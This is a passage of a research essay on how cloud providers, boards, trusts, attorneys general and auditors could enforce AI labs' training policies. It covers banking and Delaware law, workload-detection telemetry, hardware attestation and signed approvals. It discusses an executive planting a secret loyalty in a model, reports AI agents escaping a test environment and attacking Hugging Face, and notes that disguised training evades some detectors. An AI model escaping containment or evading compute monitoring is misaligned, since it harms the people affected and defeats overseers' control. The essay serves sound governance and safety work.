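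Some scholars think the duty should be narrower still. Peter Watts, editor of the leading English textbook on agency, argues that a bank should obey an authorised agent unless it actually knows the agent is acting dishonestly or deliberately ignores the dishonesty. Similarly, according to a post on Oxford Law Blogs, apparent authority is irrelevant to a bank's position in the usual *Quincecare* case. Lord Leggatt rejected Watts's view, but English judgments don't bind the New York courts that would interpret CoreWeave's contract. New York's highest court took a middle position in *Matter of Knox* (1985). A bank may normally assume that a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act in another's interests, will use entrusted money properly, but may be liable if it has notice that the fiduciary is diverting the money.

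### What counts as notice

A provider has no duty to look for breaches. Fountain Court's *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026) stresses that after *Philipp* the duty to ask arises only once a bank is on inquiry. Legally, the information that puts it on inquiry can take any form and come from anyone. An employee has no authority to give the provider orders, but information from an employee can still put the provider on inquiry.

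The standard is harder to define. In *Lipkin Gorman*, where a solicitor gambled away his clients' money, the trial judge accepted that "mere suspicion or unease" does not justify disobeying a mandate and that a bank need not play amateur detective. On appeal, Lord Justice Parker asked whether an honest and reasonable banker would have seen a serious or real possibility of fraud, even if not a probability. In *Quincecare*, Steyn listed relevant circumstances, including the customer's standing, the sum, the urgency, anything unusual about the order, and how easily the bank could check.

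A leaked memo would rarely be enough by itself. The provider can't tell whether it is genuine or current, or whether the committee has since approved the run. An anonymous complaint has the same weaknesses. A complaint from a named engineer is stronger, particularly if the engineer works on the run, identifies the job, and attaches the committee's minutes. It would probably put a provider on inquiry if it suggested that the chief executive was acting for personal ends. If it showed only a missing signature, the *Quincecare* cases would be less help, since they concern fraud. The broader rule from *East Asia* would then apply. In that case, the outsider's mistake was failing to ask about board approval.

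The committee chair's letter is better evidence than either if it shows why the committee's approval matters. It should enclose the board resolution that limits the chief executive's authority, and state that the committee has no record of approving this run. Without the resolution, the provider can't tell a limit on authority from an internal quarrel about procedure. The letter should also identify the job exactly. In *Hilton v Westminster Bank* (1926), a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque and gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque he meant to stop. The Court of Appeal thought the bank should have asked what he meant, but the House of Lords found no breach. A chair who refers only to "the large run" on an account with hundreds of jobs can't count on the provider to work out which one to question.

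The letter must also reach the right person. Under American agency law, notice to an agent counts as notice to the company if the agent has actual or apparent authority to receive it. An email to a support desk may not qualify, so an overseer would do better to send the letter to the notice address in the contract and copy the provider's general counsel.

Once a provider is put on inquiry, it has to ask somebody other than the executive it suspects. The post on Oxford Law Blogs describes a bank that escaped liability partly because it had nobody else to ask. A provider doesn't have that excuse when the lab has a general counsel and a safety committee. Because the policy requires a recorded approval, the provider can ask to see the record, which an honest chief executive could produce in minutes.

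### Where the analogy fails

The banking duty protects the customer. In *JP SPC 4 v Royal Bank of Scotland International* (2022), the Privy Council, the final appeal court for some British territories, held that a bank did not owe this duty even to the real owner of the money in an account, because the owner was not its customer. An overseer outside the lab would be further removed than that owner, and the public further still. The duty would not apply to a forbidden training run that endangers other people but makes money for the lab. Lord Leggatt wrote that a duty to combat fraud or protect innocent third parties is not an ordinary part of a banking contract, and that weighing broad policy goals is a job for legislators. A court that followed him would be unlikely to find a duty to protect the public in a contract for renting computers.

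The remedy would also come too late for a model with a secret loyalty. While Al Sanea controlled Singularis, nobody sued Daiwa in the company's name. The liquidators did so five years after the payments, having at first lacked the money to bring the case, according to Mondaq's *Eyes wide open*. The final ruling came ten years after the payments. A late remedy can still work for stolen money, because a court can order a bank to replace it. But a secretly loyal model might have been in use for years by then, and the equivalent remedy would be small. The lab could refuse to pay for the unapproved run, which would save it about $260,000 at SpaceX's June prices, or nothing if it had already committed to pay for the machines.

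A person may see a signed payment order for a large sum, while a training job arrives with a digital credential and starts automatically. Lord Leggatt accepted that the volume and speed of banking affect how much care is reasonable, and a provider handling huge numbers of automated jobs could make the same argument. But it can't rely on that argument once a human has read the chair's letter. A clause treating every use of valid credentials as the customer's own might not protect the provider either. In *Selangor*, a 1968 English case, the company had agreed that cheques signed by named people "shall be valid and binding". The judge held that the bank still could not treat that as conclusive when the signatories were making payments for their own purposes.

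The most serious difference is that a bank can hold a suspect payment by declining to act, while CoreWeave would have to interfere to stop a job on machines that OpenAI has already reserved, which its contract rarely allows. Agency law therefore gives a provider more room to question an executive's order when it asks for something new, such as supplying another 2,048 chips, lifting a limit on the account or deleting stored records. The provider can hold such a request while it checks with the lab. Holding a deletion request could preserve evidence, but only if the executive can't delete the data from the lab's own account.

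Even a short pause carries some risk. If the provider has good grounds for doubt, Lord Leggatt's reasoning suggests that waiting for an answer is part of carrying out the customer's wishes. But if the order was honest, it was valid from the start, and a provider that kept refusing after the lab had confirmed it would be in breach. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court resets the Quincecare duty* (2023) advised banks to review their customer agreements in light of *Philipp*. A lab and its provider could remove much of the doubt by agreeing in advance how long the provider may wait and whose answer it should accept.

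### Liability for helping the executive

A provider might also fear being sued for helping the chief executive breach a duty to the lab. Delaware law matters most because Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies. A claim for aiding and abetting requires a fiduciary relationship, a breach of the fiduciary's duty, the defendant's "knowing participation" in the breach, and resulting damage. Company officers are fiduciaries, but recent decisions have made knowing participation much harder to prove.

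In *Mindbody*, decided in December 2024, the chief executive of a software company, Rick Stollmeyer, wanted to sell it quickly and favoured one buyer, the investment firm Vista. He told Vista that a sale was coming about three weeks before the company's bankers formally invited it to bid. The documents that shareholders received before voting omitted this. Vista had a contractual duty to review those documents and point out omissions, but it did not point out this one. The trial court held both Stollmeyer and Vista liable. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the finding that Stollmeyer had breached his duties but reversed the one against Vista. It held that participating in somebody else's breach requires "substantial assistance", which it distinguished from "passive awareness" of the breach.

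In June 2025, the Supreme Court reversed a judgment of about $199 million against TransCanada in *In re Columbia Pipeline Group, Inc. Merger Litigation* (Traynor, 2025). Two executives of Columbia, a gas pipeline company, had sold it to TransCanada while looking forward to retiring on large payouts. The trial court found that TransCanada should have realised they were putting themselves first. The Supreme Court required more than this. To be liable, a defendant must actually know about the breach and that its own conduct is wrongful. Documents in its possession can help to prove that knowledge, but proof that it should have known is not enough.

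Both defendants were buyers, whom the law expects to bargain for themselves, and courts have been more willing to let claims proceed against other kinds of defendants. In January 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, refused to dismiss a claim against an investor whose employee had allegedly betrayed a company he helped to manage. The court treated the employee's knowledge as the investor's. A provider could be in the same position if one of its employees held office at the lab and joined in the scheme. In February the court dismissed claims against the buyer of EngageSmart but not against EngageSmart's financial adviser, according to *Aiding & Abetting* (2026). A cloud provider falls somewhere between the two, because it works for the company like an adviser, but like a buyer it negotiates at arm's length and sees little of what happens inside.

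A chief executive who ordered the unapproved run to plant a secret loyalty would very probably breach their fiduciary duty, since a fiduciary acts in bad faith by intentionally pursuing a purpose other than the company's interests. Skipping the committee to beat a rival to market would be a much less clear case, and courts consider how clear a violation is, among other factors. Some lab agreements may complicate this further, because a Delaware limited liability company can remove its managers' fiduciary duties if its operating agreement does so plainly.

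Supplying 2,048 chips for a day looks more like substantial assistance than Vista's silence did. The provider's lawyers would reply that the lab had reserved the machines months earlier and the provider merely left them on. Their argument about knowledge would be stronger, because a provider whose contract forbids it to suspend service can say it believed it was legally obliged to continue. A plaintiff would have to prove that it actually knew otherwise. The chair's letter would help to show that the provider knew of the breach, but it would be weaker evidence that the provider knew its own conduct was wrong.

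Liability for wrongly stopping the run is much simpler. The lab would have to prove a promise, a breach and a loss, and the provider's good intentions would generally be no defence. In *Westpac v MAP* (2011), a New Zealand bank had refused to make a payment because it believed that doing so would dishonestly assist a breach of trust. The court held that even a reasonable belief was not enough, and that the bank would have escaped liability only if it had been right. New York courts need not follow that decision, but a provider's lawyers would be unwise to expect more leniency from them.

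The chief executive could have the lab sue over a stoppage immediately, whereas a claim against the provider for helping the chief executive would normally have to wait for a new board, a liquidator, or shareholders suing on the lab's behalf. A provider that thinks only of its own liability will therefore keep the machines running in all but the clearest cases, and will act on its doubts only by asking questions and delaying requests that it can safely delay.

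| What the provider knows | Its position if it carries on | What it may do without a special arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The order came with valid credentials | Safe, because the lab is bound through apparent authority | Obey; it need not look for breaches |
| The lab has a training policy that requires approval | Safe, because it may assume that the committee approved | Obey, or ask to see the approval |
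| A leaked memo or anonymous complaint alleges a breach | Probably safe, because this is only suspicion | Put the question to the lab's general counsel or board; a pause would be hard to defend |
| A named employee supplies specific documents | Probably on inquiry if they suggest dishonesty; less certain if they show only a missing approval | Ask, and briefly hold new requests, such as for more chips or for deletion |
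| The committee chair sends the board's limit on the executive's authority and reports no approval | Probably on inquiry; the lab may be able to refuse to pay for the run | Ask for the approval record and hold new requests until the answer comes; switching off machines already in use still risks a breach of contract |
| Clear evidence shows that the executive is using the run against the lab's interests | Possible liability for actively helping, if it also knows that its help is wrongful | Refuse new help; stopping the run is defensible only if the evidence proves right and the contract or the law excuses the stop |
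| The lab's board cancels the order by a valid resolution | It can no longer reasonably rely on the executive's authority | Treat the resolution as the customer's instruction, and pause if the contract allows a pause at the customer's request |
| A court orders the provider to stop the run | In contempt of court if it disobeys | Stop the run |

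## Choosing who should hold the right

Without a court order or a board resolution, an overseer's best evidence only gives the provider a reason to ask questions. To make the provider stop a job, the overseer needs a contractual right, and somebody has to hold it. Four questions help to compare the candidates:

- Is it a legal person, able to sign a contract and sue on it?
- Who appoints and removes the people who run it?
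- If it does nothing, who can make it act?
- Can it pay for a lawsuit?

A candidate is a poor choice to hold the right if the lab's chief executive has any control over it, such as the power to replace its members or cut off its funding.

### A board or one of its committees

A board's resolution to cancel a training run is the lab's own order, so the board needs no separate right against the provider. The provider only needs to have agreed to pause at the customer's request and to know whose signature to accept. The board can also use the lab's money and lawyers. But chief executives usually sit on their own boards, as Sam Altman does at OpenAI and Dario Amodei does at Anthropic.

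A committee can exclude the chief executive, but it is part of the company and not a separate legal person, so it can't sign a contract in its own name or sue. If a cloud contract gives "the safety committee" a right to stop jobs, the right belongs to the company. The committee's members can use it only while they keep their seats and the board doesn't curtail their powers. The contract could name individual directors instead, but few of them would want to sue a provider at their own expense, and a director who left for a competitor would keep the right.

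OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the leading real example. It is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that has controlled OpenAI Group PBC since a restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI Group PBC runs the business and is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must take a stated public purpose into account. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the committee's powers, along with other commitments OpenAI made so that the state would not oppose the restructuring.

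Under paragraph 9, the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and a contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including" a halt to a model's release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's risk thresholds. The memorandum doesn't mention halting a training run, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a halt to release is the most the committee can order. The committee could reply that a forbidden run is an action on safety and so needs its approval. That contract should settle the question, so anyone relying on the committee would need to read it.

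The committee also belongs to a different legal entity from OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the customer in CoreWeave's 2025 contract. A letter from the committee's chair is therefore not clearly a customer's request, and CoreWeave might breach confidentiality by answering it.

The contract between the Foundation and the PBC might still help, because OpenAI gave CoreWeave a warranty about its other contracts. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private lawsuit against the company, OpenAI Group PBC is the new name of OpenAI OpCo, LLC. If that is right, the PBC's contract with the Foundation is one of those contracts, and CoreWeave could reasonably ask about a training run that the committee hadn't approved.

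The committee is well informed. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives whatever information its directors receive. The Foundation's board, which sits above the committee, is less independent. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' review of the deal's first year, nine of its 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a director who is not on the PBC's board.

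That board could narrow the committee's authority, which rests on a written consent the board adopted in September 2024. The board would have to give California advance notice of a material change, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period and does not require anyone's approval.

The *OpenAI Report Card* also treats proper staffing of the committee as a requirement of the deal, but the memorandum contains no such clause. It does require the PBC to supply, for free, the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The committee could therefore borrow engineers to assess a suspicious run, but those engineers would work for the company the committee oversees.

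### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board has dismissed a chief executive once, on November 17, 2023, when it removed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft was then OpenAI's largest investor and main cloud provider. Within three days, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, and the letter said Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them.

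Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the new board. The Tech Justice Law Project complaint attributes the dismissal to safety concerns. The board's announcement did not give that reason, and according to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that later reviewed the events concluded that product safety was not the cause. The episode is better evidence of how long a board can resist its chief executive than of how it would enforce a safety rule.

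The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it lost because the staff and the main provider sided with him. If it had also held a right to stop training jobs, that right would have passed to the new directors within days, and they could have given it up.

Five days is still much longer than the 24-hour unapproved run, so an order to stop that run would have worked before the board fell. Employees may also be less willing to threaten to resign over one paused job than over the loss of a chief executive. A committee with a narrow right to stop jobs could therefore survive using it, even if a board that dismisses a popular executive doesn't.

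Microsoft's part in the episode is more worrying for the design of such a right. A provider that hires a lab's executive and staff can give them the same kind of machines, and the lab's training policy would no longer apply to what they train. Nothing suggests that Microsoft owed OpenAI's board a duty not to make the offer. A lab's leaders may also have personal ties to a provider. About two months after the California memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, an AI chip company that also rents out computing power. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all hold shares in Cerebras, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

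### A separate trust or foundation

A foundation with its own legal identity can sign a contract with a provider and sue if the provider breaches it, and it keeps its right when its directors leave. In an ordinary trust, the trustees hold the right on the trust's behalf and pass it to their successors.

The OpenAI Foundation would therefore be a better holder than its committee. The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. It could probably afford a lawsuit, since Delaware's attorney general has described it as one of the world's largest nonprofits. But much of its wealth depends on the PBC's success, so it would lose money by halting valuable work.

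Critics disagree about how much the OpenAI nonprofit's control of the business is worth. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, was more positive. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the outcome as still contrary to the charity's mission, but a substantial improvement on the original plan. The coalition most valued the requirement that the PBC's directors put the mission above shareholders' interests in safety decisions.

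Anthropic has a trust instead. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* introduced it as a body of five people with no financial interest in the company, who would gradually gain the power to choose most of its board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, the trust now elects and removes a majority of the directors through a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no economic rights and no vote on general matters. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The chief executive therefore doesn't appoint them, which is a strength in an overseer.

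The trust has only indirect power over a training run. It would have to persuade or replace its directors, who would then have to pass a resolution cancelling the run and get the provider to accept it. Even the right to fill a majority of seats may not be enough if some are empty. On October 7, 2026, before the planned stock market listing, the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four was vacant. According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie, so if the trust's three directors had voted to stop a run and the other three had voted to continue, the chief executive who ordered the run could have kept it going.

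*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Bilanz, says the trust can stop company decisions. The prospectus's cover page describes only the trust's power over directors, so any veto probably works through the board or separate terms in the trust agreement.

Anthropic's founders also have considerable power. When Anthropic goes public, a company owned by its seven co-founders will receive one special share carrying 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. This control ends once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule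 the trust. An executive and the staff of OpenAI defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and a similar alliance at Anthropic could apparently defeat the trust by voting.

Stockholders could also override an earlier version of the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Anthropic's outside lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that the threat of such a vote could be enough to stop trustees from opposing stockholders. But an override also protects the company from trustees who choose their own successors and might act foolishly or in their own interest.

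The lawyers also said that the company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough, could enforce the trust. If those terms still apply, a trust that ignored a forbidden training run would answer mainly to the company it is supposed to check. Class T stock also pays nothing, and the trust may depend on Anthropic for its legal budget.

The current trust and founder agreements are now public. They are Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the prospectus, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Before anyone relies on the trust as an overseer, a lawyer should check the agreements to see who can override the trust, how quickly, and who pays its legal costs. Most importantly, the lawyer should check whether an override could force the trustees to give up a contract they had signed with a provider.

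The trustees may also lack the necessary expertise. Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Trustees who meet occasionally can choose directors well, but they would need technical staff to judge a training run within hours.

### Stockholders of a benefit corporation

Stockholders might try to enforce a lab's public purpose themselves, since Anthropic and OpenAI's PBC are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and its stated public benefit. Under section 367, only stockholders may sue to enforce that balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

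In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, stockholders would need $10 billion in shares to sue. Once Anthropic lists, they will need only $2 million, and many investment funds could easily meet that threshold. The public can't sue, although its interests are part of the balance. According to loops, Anthropic's trust owns a single share with no economic rights, so it apparently can't sue alone either and would have to join with larger stockholders.

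Such a suit would be hard to win. The statute protects directors whose balancing decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. If a chief executive secretly ordered a run, the board might not have made any decision to challenge. Even if the stockholders won, they would get a judgment against the directors, not authority to instruct the provider. The position is less clear for OpenAI, because its charter requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission in safety matters. A court would have to decide whether the 2% threshold applies to a suit based on that clause.

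### A state attorney general

California's memorandum with OpenAI shows that a state can hold a contract right against a lab. The attorney general signed it on behalf of the people of California, and OpenAI can't end it without the state's written consent. San Francisco's Superior Court has jurisdiction over disputes.

In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice announced similar commitments, including the Foundation's control over the PBC's board and the committee's power to halt releases. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". Both states reserved the right to go to court, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*.

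The attorneys general can try to enforce the undertakings, and the Foundation can enforce its own contract with the PBC. OpenAI's employees, its cloud providers and the committee are not parties to the California memorandum. If OpenAI stripped the committee of its powers in breach of that memorandum, California could ask a judge to restore them. The memorandum wouldn't let California tell CoreWeave to stop a job, although an attorney general or another regulator may have statutory powers over a provider.

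Its protections are also slow. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, or a charter amendment that materially weakens the Foundation's rights. This gives the state time to challenge a restructuring, but the unapproved run takes one day, and nobody has to tell the state about it.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, but apparently not on the basis of these undertakings. The suit concerns the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers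 the community. Neither the complaint's introduction nor the Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), mentions the 2025 memorandum.

The undertakings may have been a poor fit because they mostly concern who controls OpenAI and which committee reviews its work. OpenAI could keep those promises while running a badly secured test. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls while failing to follow its own internal policies. If a court accepts that theory, a lab that publicly claims to keep its training policy could face a suit for deception if it breaks that policy. A policy that the lab never mentions in public would be harder to enforce this way.

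California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct it is suing over, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major lab has identified, and said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards.

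The case shows an attorney general's strengths and weaknesses as an overseer. A lab can't fire the state's lawyers, and they can issue subpoenas and sue without its money. But California didn't sue until almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and it complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents. OpenAI's committee chair has a right to far more information, but he belongs to the Foundation, which the state is suing.

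Outsiders also can do little to make an attorney general act. PYMNTS reported that California declined to join Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI because it saw no compelling public interest in joining. In May 2026, a coalition of over 50 organisations asked the state to reopen its deal with OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), but the state was free to refuse.

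### An institution hired for the task

A lab could instead hire an audit firm, a trust company or a specialist nonprofit. Unlike the other candidates, such an institution is set up to sign contracts, keep technical staff on call overnight, and answer a provider within minutes.

There is a recent precedent in the social media industry. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with a coalition of attorneys general over harms to children, and the terms include an independent auditor to oversee compliance, according to the California Attorney General. But an auditor may not have the power to stop violations. A voluntary arrangement would also lack the state government backing that a settlement has.

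An institution that the lab hires and can dismiss will be reluctant to offend the leadership. It may want the contract renewed, or hope for work from other labs. It may also fear liability for stopping a job by mistake, and so wait until it is certain, by which time the run has finished. The usual remedies are a long fixed term, fees paid in advance, and an agreement that the lab needs an independent body's consent to dismiss the institution. The lab could also promise to cover the institution's legal costs and any damages for honest mistakes, ideally from money that the leadership can't withhold.

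Someone must also be able to make the institution act. If its only contract is with the lab, then in practice the lab's chief executive decides whether to complain when the institution fails to stop the chief executive's own training run. A foundation or an attorney general should therefore have a right to enforce that contract.

### An overseer that abuses its power

An overseer who can stop a lab's training could use the threat to extract money, favour a competitor or win an internal dispute. The cost of a halt depends heavily on what the overseer can stop. At SpaceX's June prices, mistakenly halting the unapproved run would waste about $10,800 of computing an hour. Freezing all 325,000 chips under that contract would waste about $1.7 million an hour, or over $200 million in five days, not counting any delay to the lab's products.

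Each candidate might misuse the right for different reasons. Directors might use a stop in a struggle over the chief executive's job, while trustees who choose their own successors may answer to almost nobody. A hired firm may also work for the lab's rivals. Attorneys general are politicians with local interests. For example, California's memorandum protects OpenAI's mission, but it also requires notice before OpenAI moves its headquarters out of the state, and its preamble praises the company's contribution to jobs and tax revenue.

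Outsiders may try to use an overseer as well. When California declined to join Musk's suit, it expressed concern that Musk might be trying to use OpenAI's charitable assets for personal ends, PYMNTS reported. A Musk-led group had earlier bid $97 billion for OpenAI. A competitor would be tempted to use an overseer that any complainant could force to act.

These dangers are a reason to keep the right narrow rather than leave it out. An overseer that can only briefly pause a named job can cause delay, but it can't train a model, so it can't plant a secret loyalty in one as a chief executive could. The overseer should therefore have no power to start or alter jobs.

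The best arrangement would divide the work between a separate foundation or trust, which would hold the right and enough money to defend it, and a hired institution, which would watch for breaches and send stop instructions. An attorney general could enforce the foundation's duties if the foundation did nothing. At OpenAI, the Foundation could hold the right, but only directors who do not sit on the PBC's board, currently two people, should control its use. At Anthropic, the trust would need its own contract with each provider, a budget, and protection against founders and employees voting to take the contract away.

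| Candidate | Can it hold a contract right? | Who appoints and removes its members? | Who can make it act? | Can it pay for a lawsuit? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's board | It acts for the lab, which holds the right | Stockholders or a controlling body | Stockholders, within limits | Yes, with the lab's money | The chief executive sits on it, or staff and investors force it out |
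| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No; the Foundation would hold it | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | Only with the Foundation's money | The board narrows its powers |
| OpenAI Foundation | Yes | Its own board, nine of whose 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | Probably | It protects the value of its own stake |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, through its trustees | The trustees | On the 2023 terms, the company and some stockholders | Unclear; its stock pays nothing | Founders and employees overrule it |
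| A state attorney general | Yes, on the state's behalf | The state's voters | Nobody outside government, in most cases | Yes | It acts slowly or for political reasons |
| A hired institution | Yes | Its own owners or board; the contract decides who can replace it | Whoever can enforce its contract | Only if the lab pays in advance or covers its costs | It depends on the lab for work |

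## Turning a training policy into conditions a provider can apply

The provider's staff know too little about a training run to judge whether it is dangerous or whether the policy is wise, no matter who has the right to stop a job. The policy therefore has to become a list of conditions that the provider can check against facts it already has or against a document that someone else has signed.

### What a provider can observe

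A provider always knows which machines a customer has and for how many hours, because it bills for them. Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six providers, judged these records very hard for a customer to falsify. Providers also log power use and the network traffic between machines to keep them running well, and some log how busy each chip and its memory are. They don't normally collect the customer's code, training data or settings, and no log records what a run is for. A contract can further limit what the provider sees, as CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI does.

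A provider can multiply chips by hours to work out how much computing a customer could have used. Heim and colleagues rated this as feasible, but it gives only an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs.

To tell training from other work, a provider has to recognise training's patterns of power use and traffic. Heim and colleagues thought this was probably feasible for very large jobs. Earlier researchers built classifiers that recognised AI work with 95% accuracy, but mostly on jobs they ran themselves. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

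Detection has since improved. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine routine readings, such as power and temperature, from nine models of chip. Their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, reached 97% on a single chip by measuring its power supply with an outside probe that the chip's operator does not control. Both teams detected some kinds of disguised training less reliably. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found in simulated data that one power meter for a whole building could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, though other work with a regular rhythm could also set off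 the alarm.

A provider could also ask the lab what its machines are doing and check the answer. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one chip. Its monitor caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip independently raised false alarms this often, 2,048 chips would produce roughly 5,600 a day. A provider would have to combine the readings from many chips before acting on any of them.

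Even a perfect detector would be of limited use here, because a run the committee has approved looks exactly like one it hasn't. Detection is most useful for checking a lab's claim that certain machines do no training at all.

### Attested hardware

Some newer chips can use attestation to prove what they are running. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and an outsider can trace the signature to the manufacturer (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used attestation to prove which dataset and which operation produced a model, without revealing the data or the model. Their prototype slowed common operations by less than 11%. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) had the trainer produce a checkable record of the data it used. They tested the method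 on models of up to 2 billion parameters, and training took at most 1.19 times as long.

Scale has been the main obstacle. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) said that the protected mode on AI chips did not yet cover work spread across several chips. The Blackwell paper describes a system that does, and the chipmaker NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a full rack of 72 chips. The unapproved run would need 29 such racks.

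The provider could instead run the training itself and sign the record. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a small platform that does this, but it accepts only workflows its operators have approved in advance. A leading lab would probably not accept this restriction, because its engineers constantly rewrite their training code.

These methods could make rules about data enforceable, which was considered infeasible in the 2024 analysis. But they only establish which data the lab used, so someone still has to decide which data the lab is allowed to use and tell the provider.

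### Sorting the rules

A lab can sort its policy by asking who is able to check each rule. The rules below are invented but typical.

| Rule in the training policy | Who can check it | Condition for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| No project may use more than 4,000 chips at once | The provider | Refuse requests above the limit |
| Training takes place only in named data centers | The provider | Refuse requests for machines elsewhere |
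| The research division has a monthly limit on chip-hours | The provider | Count the hours and refuse the excess |
| Large runs need the safety committee's approval | The committee, by signature | Require a signed approval that matches the request |
| Reviewers must check training data for signs of a secret loyalty | The reviewers, by signature | Require their signature on a fingerprint of the data |
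| A model must pass safety tests before its training continues | The testers, by signature | Release the next block of chip-hours when they sign |
| No run may serve an executive's private ends | Nobody, reliably | None |
| Staff must weigh the risks in good faith | Nobody, reliably | None |

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. Without attested hardware, the provider can confirm that the reviewers signed a fingerprint but has to take the lab's word that the training run uses the data it was computed from.

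The two rules that nobody can check are close to being the most important. A lab can partly enforce them by having the committee question the people behind a run about its purpose and sign only if it is satisfied with the answers. The provider then enforces the questioning rather than the rules themselves, so a committee that accepts a false answer will approve a bad run.

### Rewriting a rule

Suppose the policy says "large training runs require the approval of the safety committee". A provider can't tell what counts as large, what an approval looks like or who may give it. It could apply a rule such as "no run above 10,000 chip-hours starts without an approval signed by the committee".

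The signature should be digital. Each committee member holds a secret key, and the provider holds matching public keys, with which it can check a signature but can't make one. The approval would be a short file stating:

- the account and the job it covers
- the most chips and hours the job may use
- the date on which it expires
- fingerprints of the code and data that the committee reviewed

The provider's software compares the file with the request and checks the signatures. The contract should also specify how many members must sign, when several jobs count as one run, and how the committee replaces a lost key. The leadership must not be able to register new keys, or it could approve its own runs.

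Requiring an approval also blocks a run by default, even if no committee member knows about it, whereas a stop instruction works only if the overseer hears of the run in time.

In a more ambitious version, training can proceed only if every required party has signed cryptographically. Ansari rates this version as speculative and writes that "no prototype exists". But a provider can use its ordinary software to check a signature before it hands over machines, and Ansari rates refusing access as something providers can already do.

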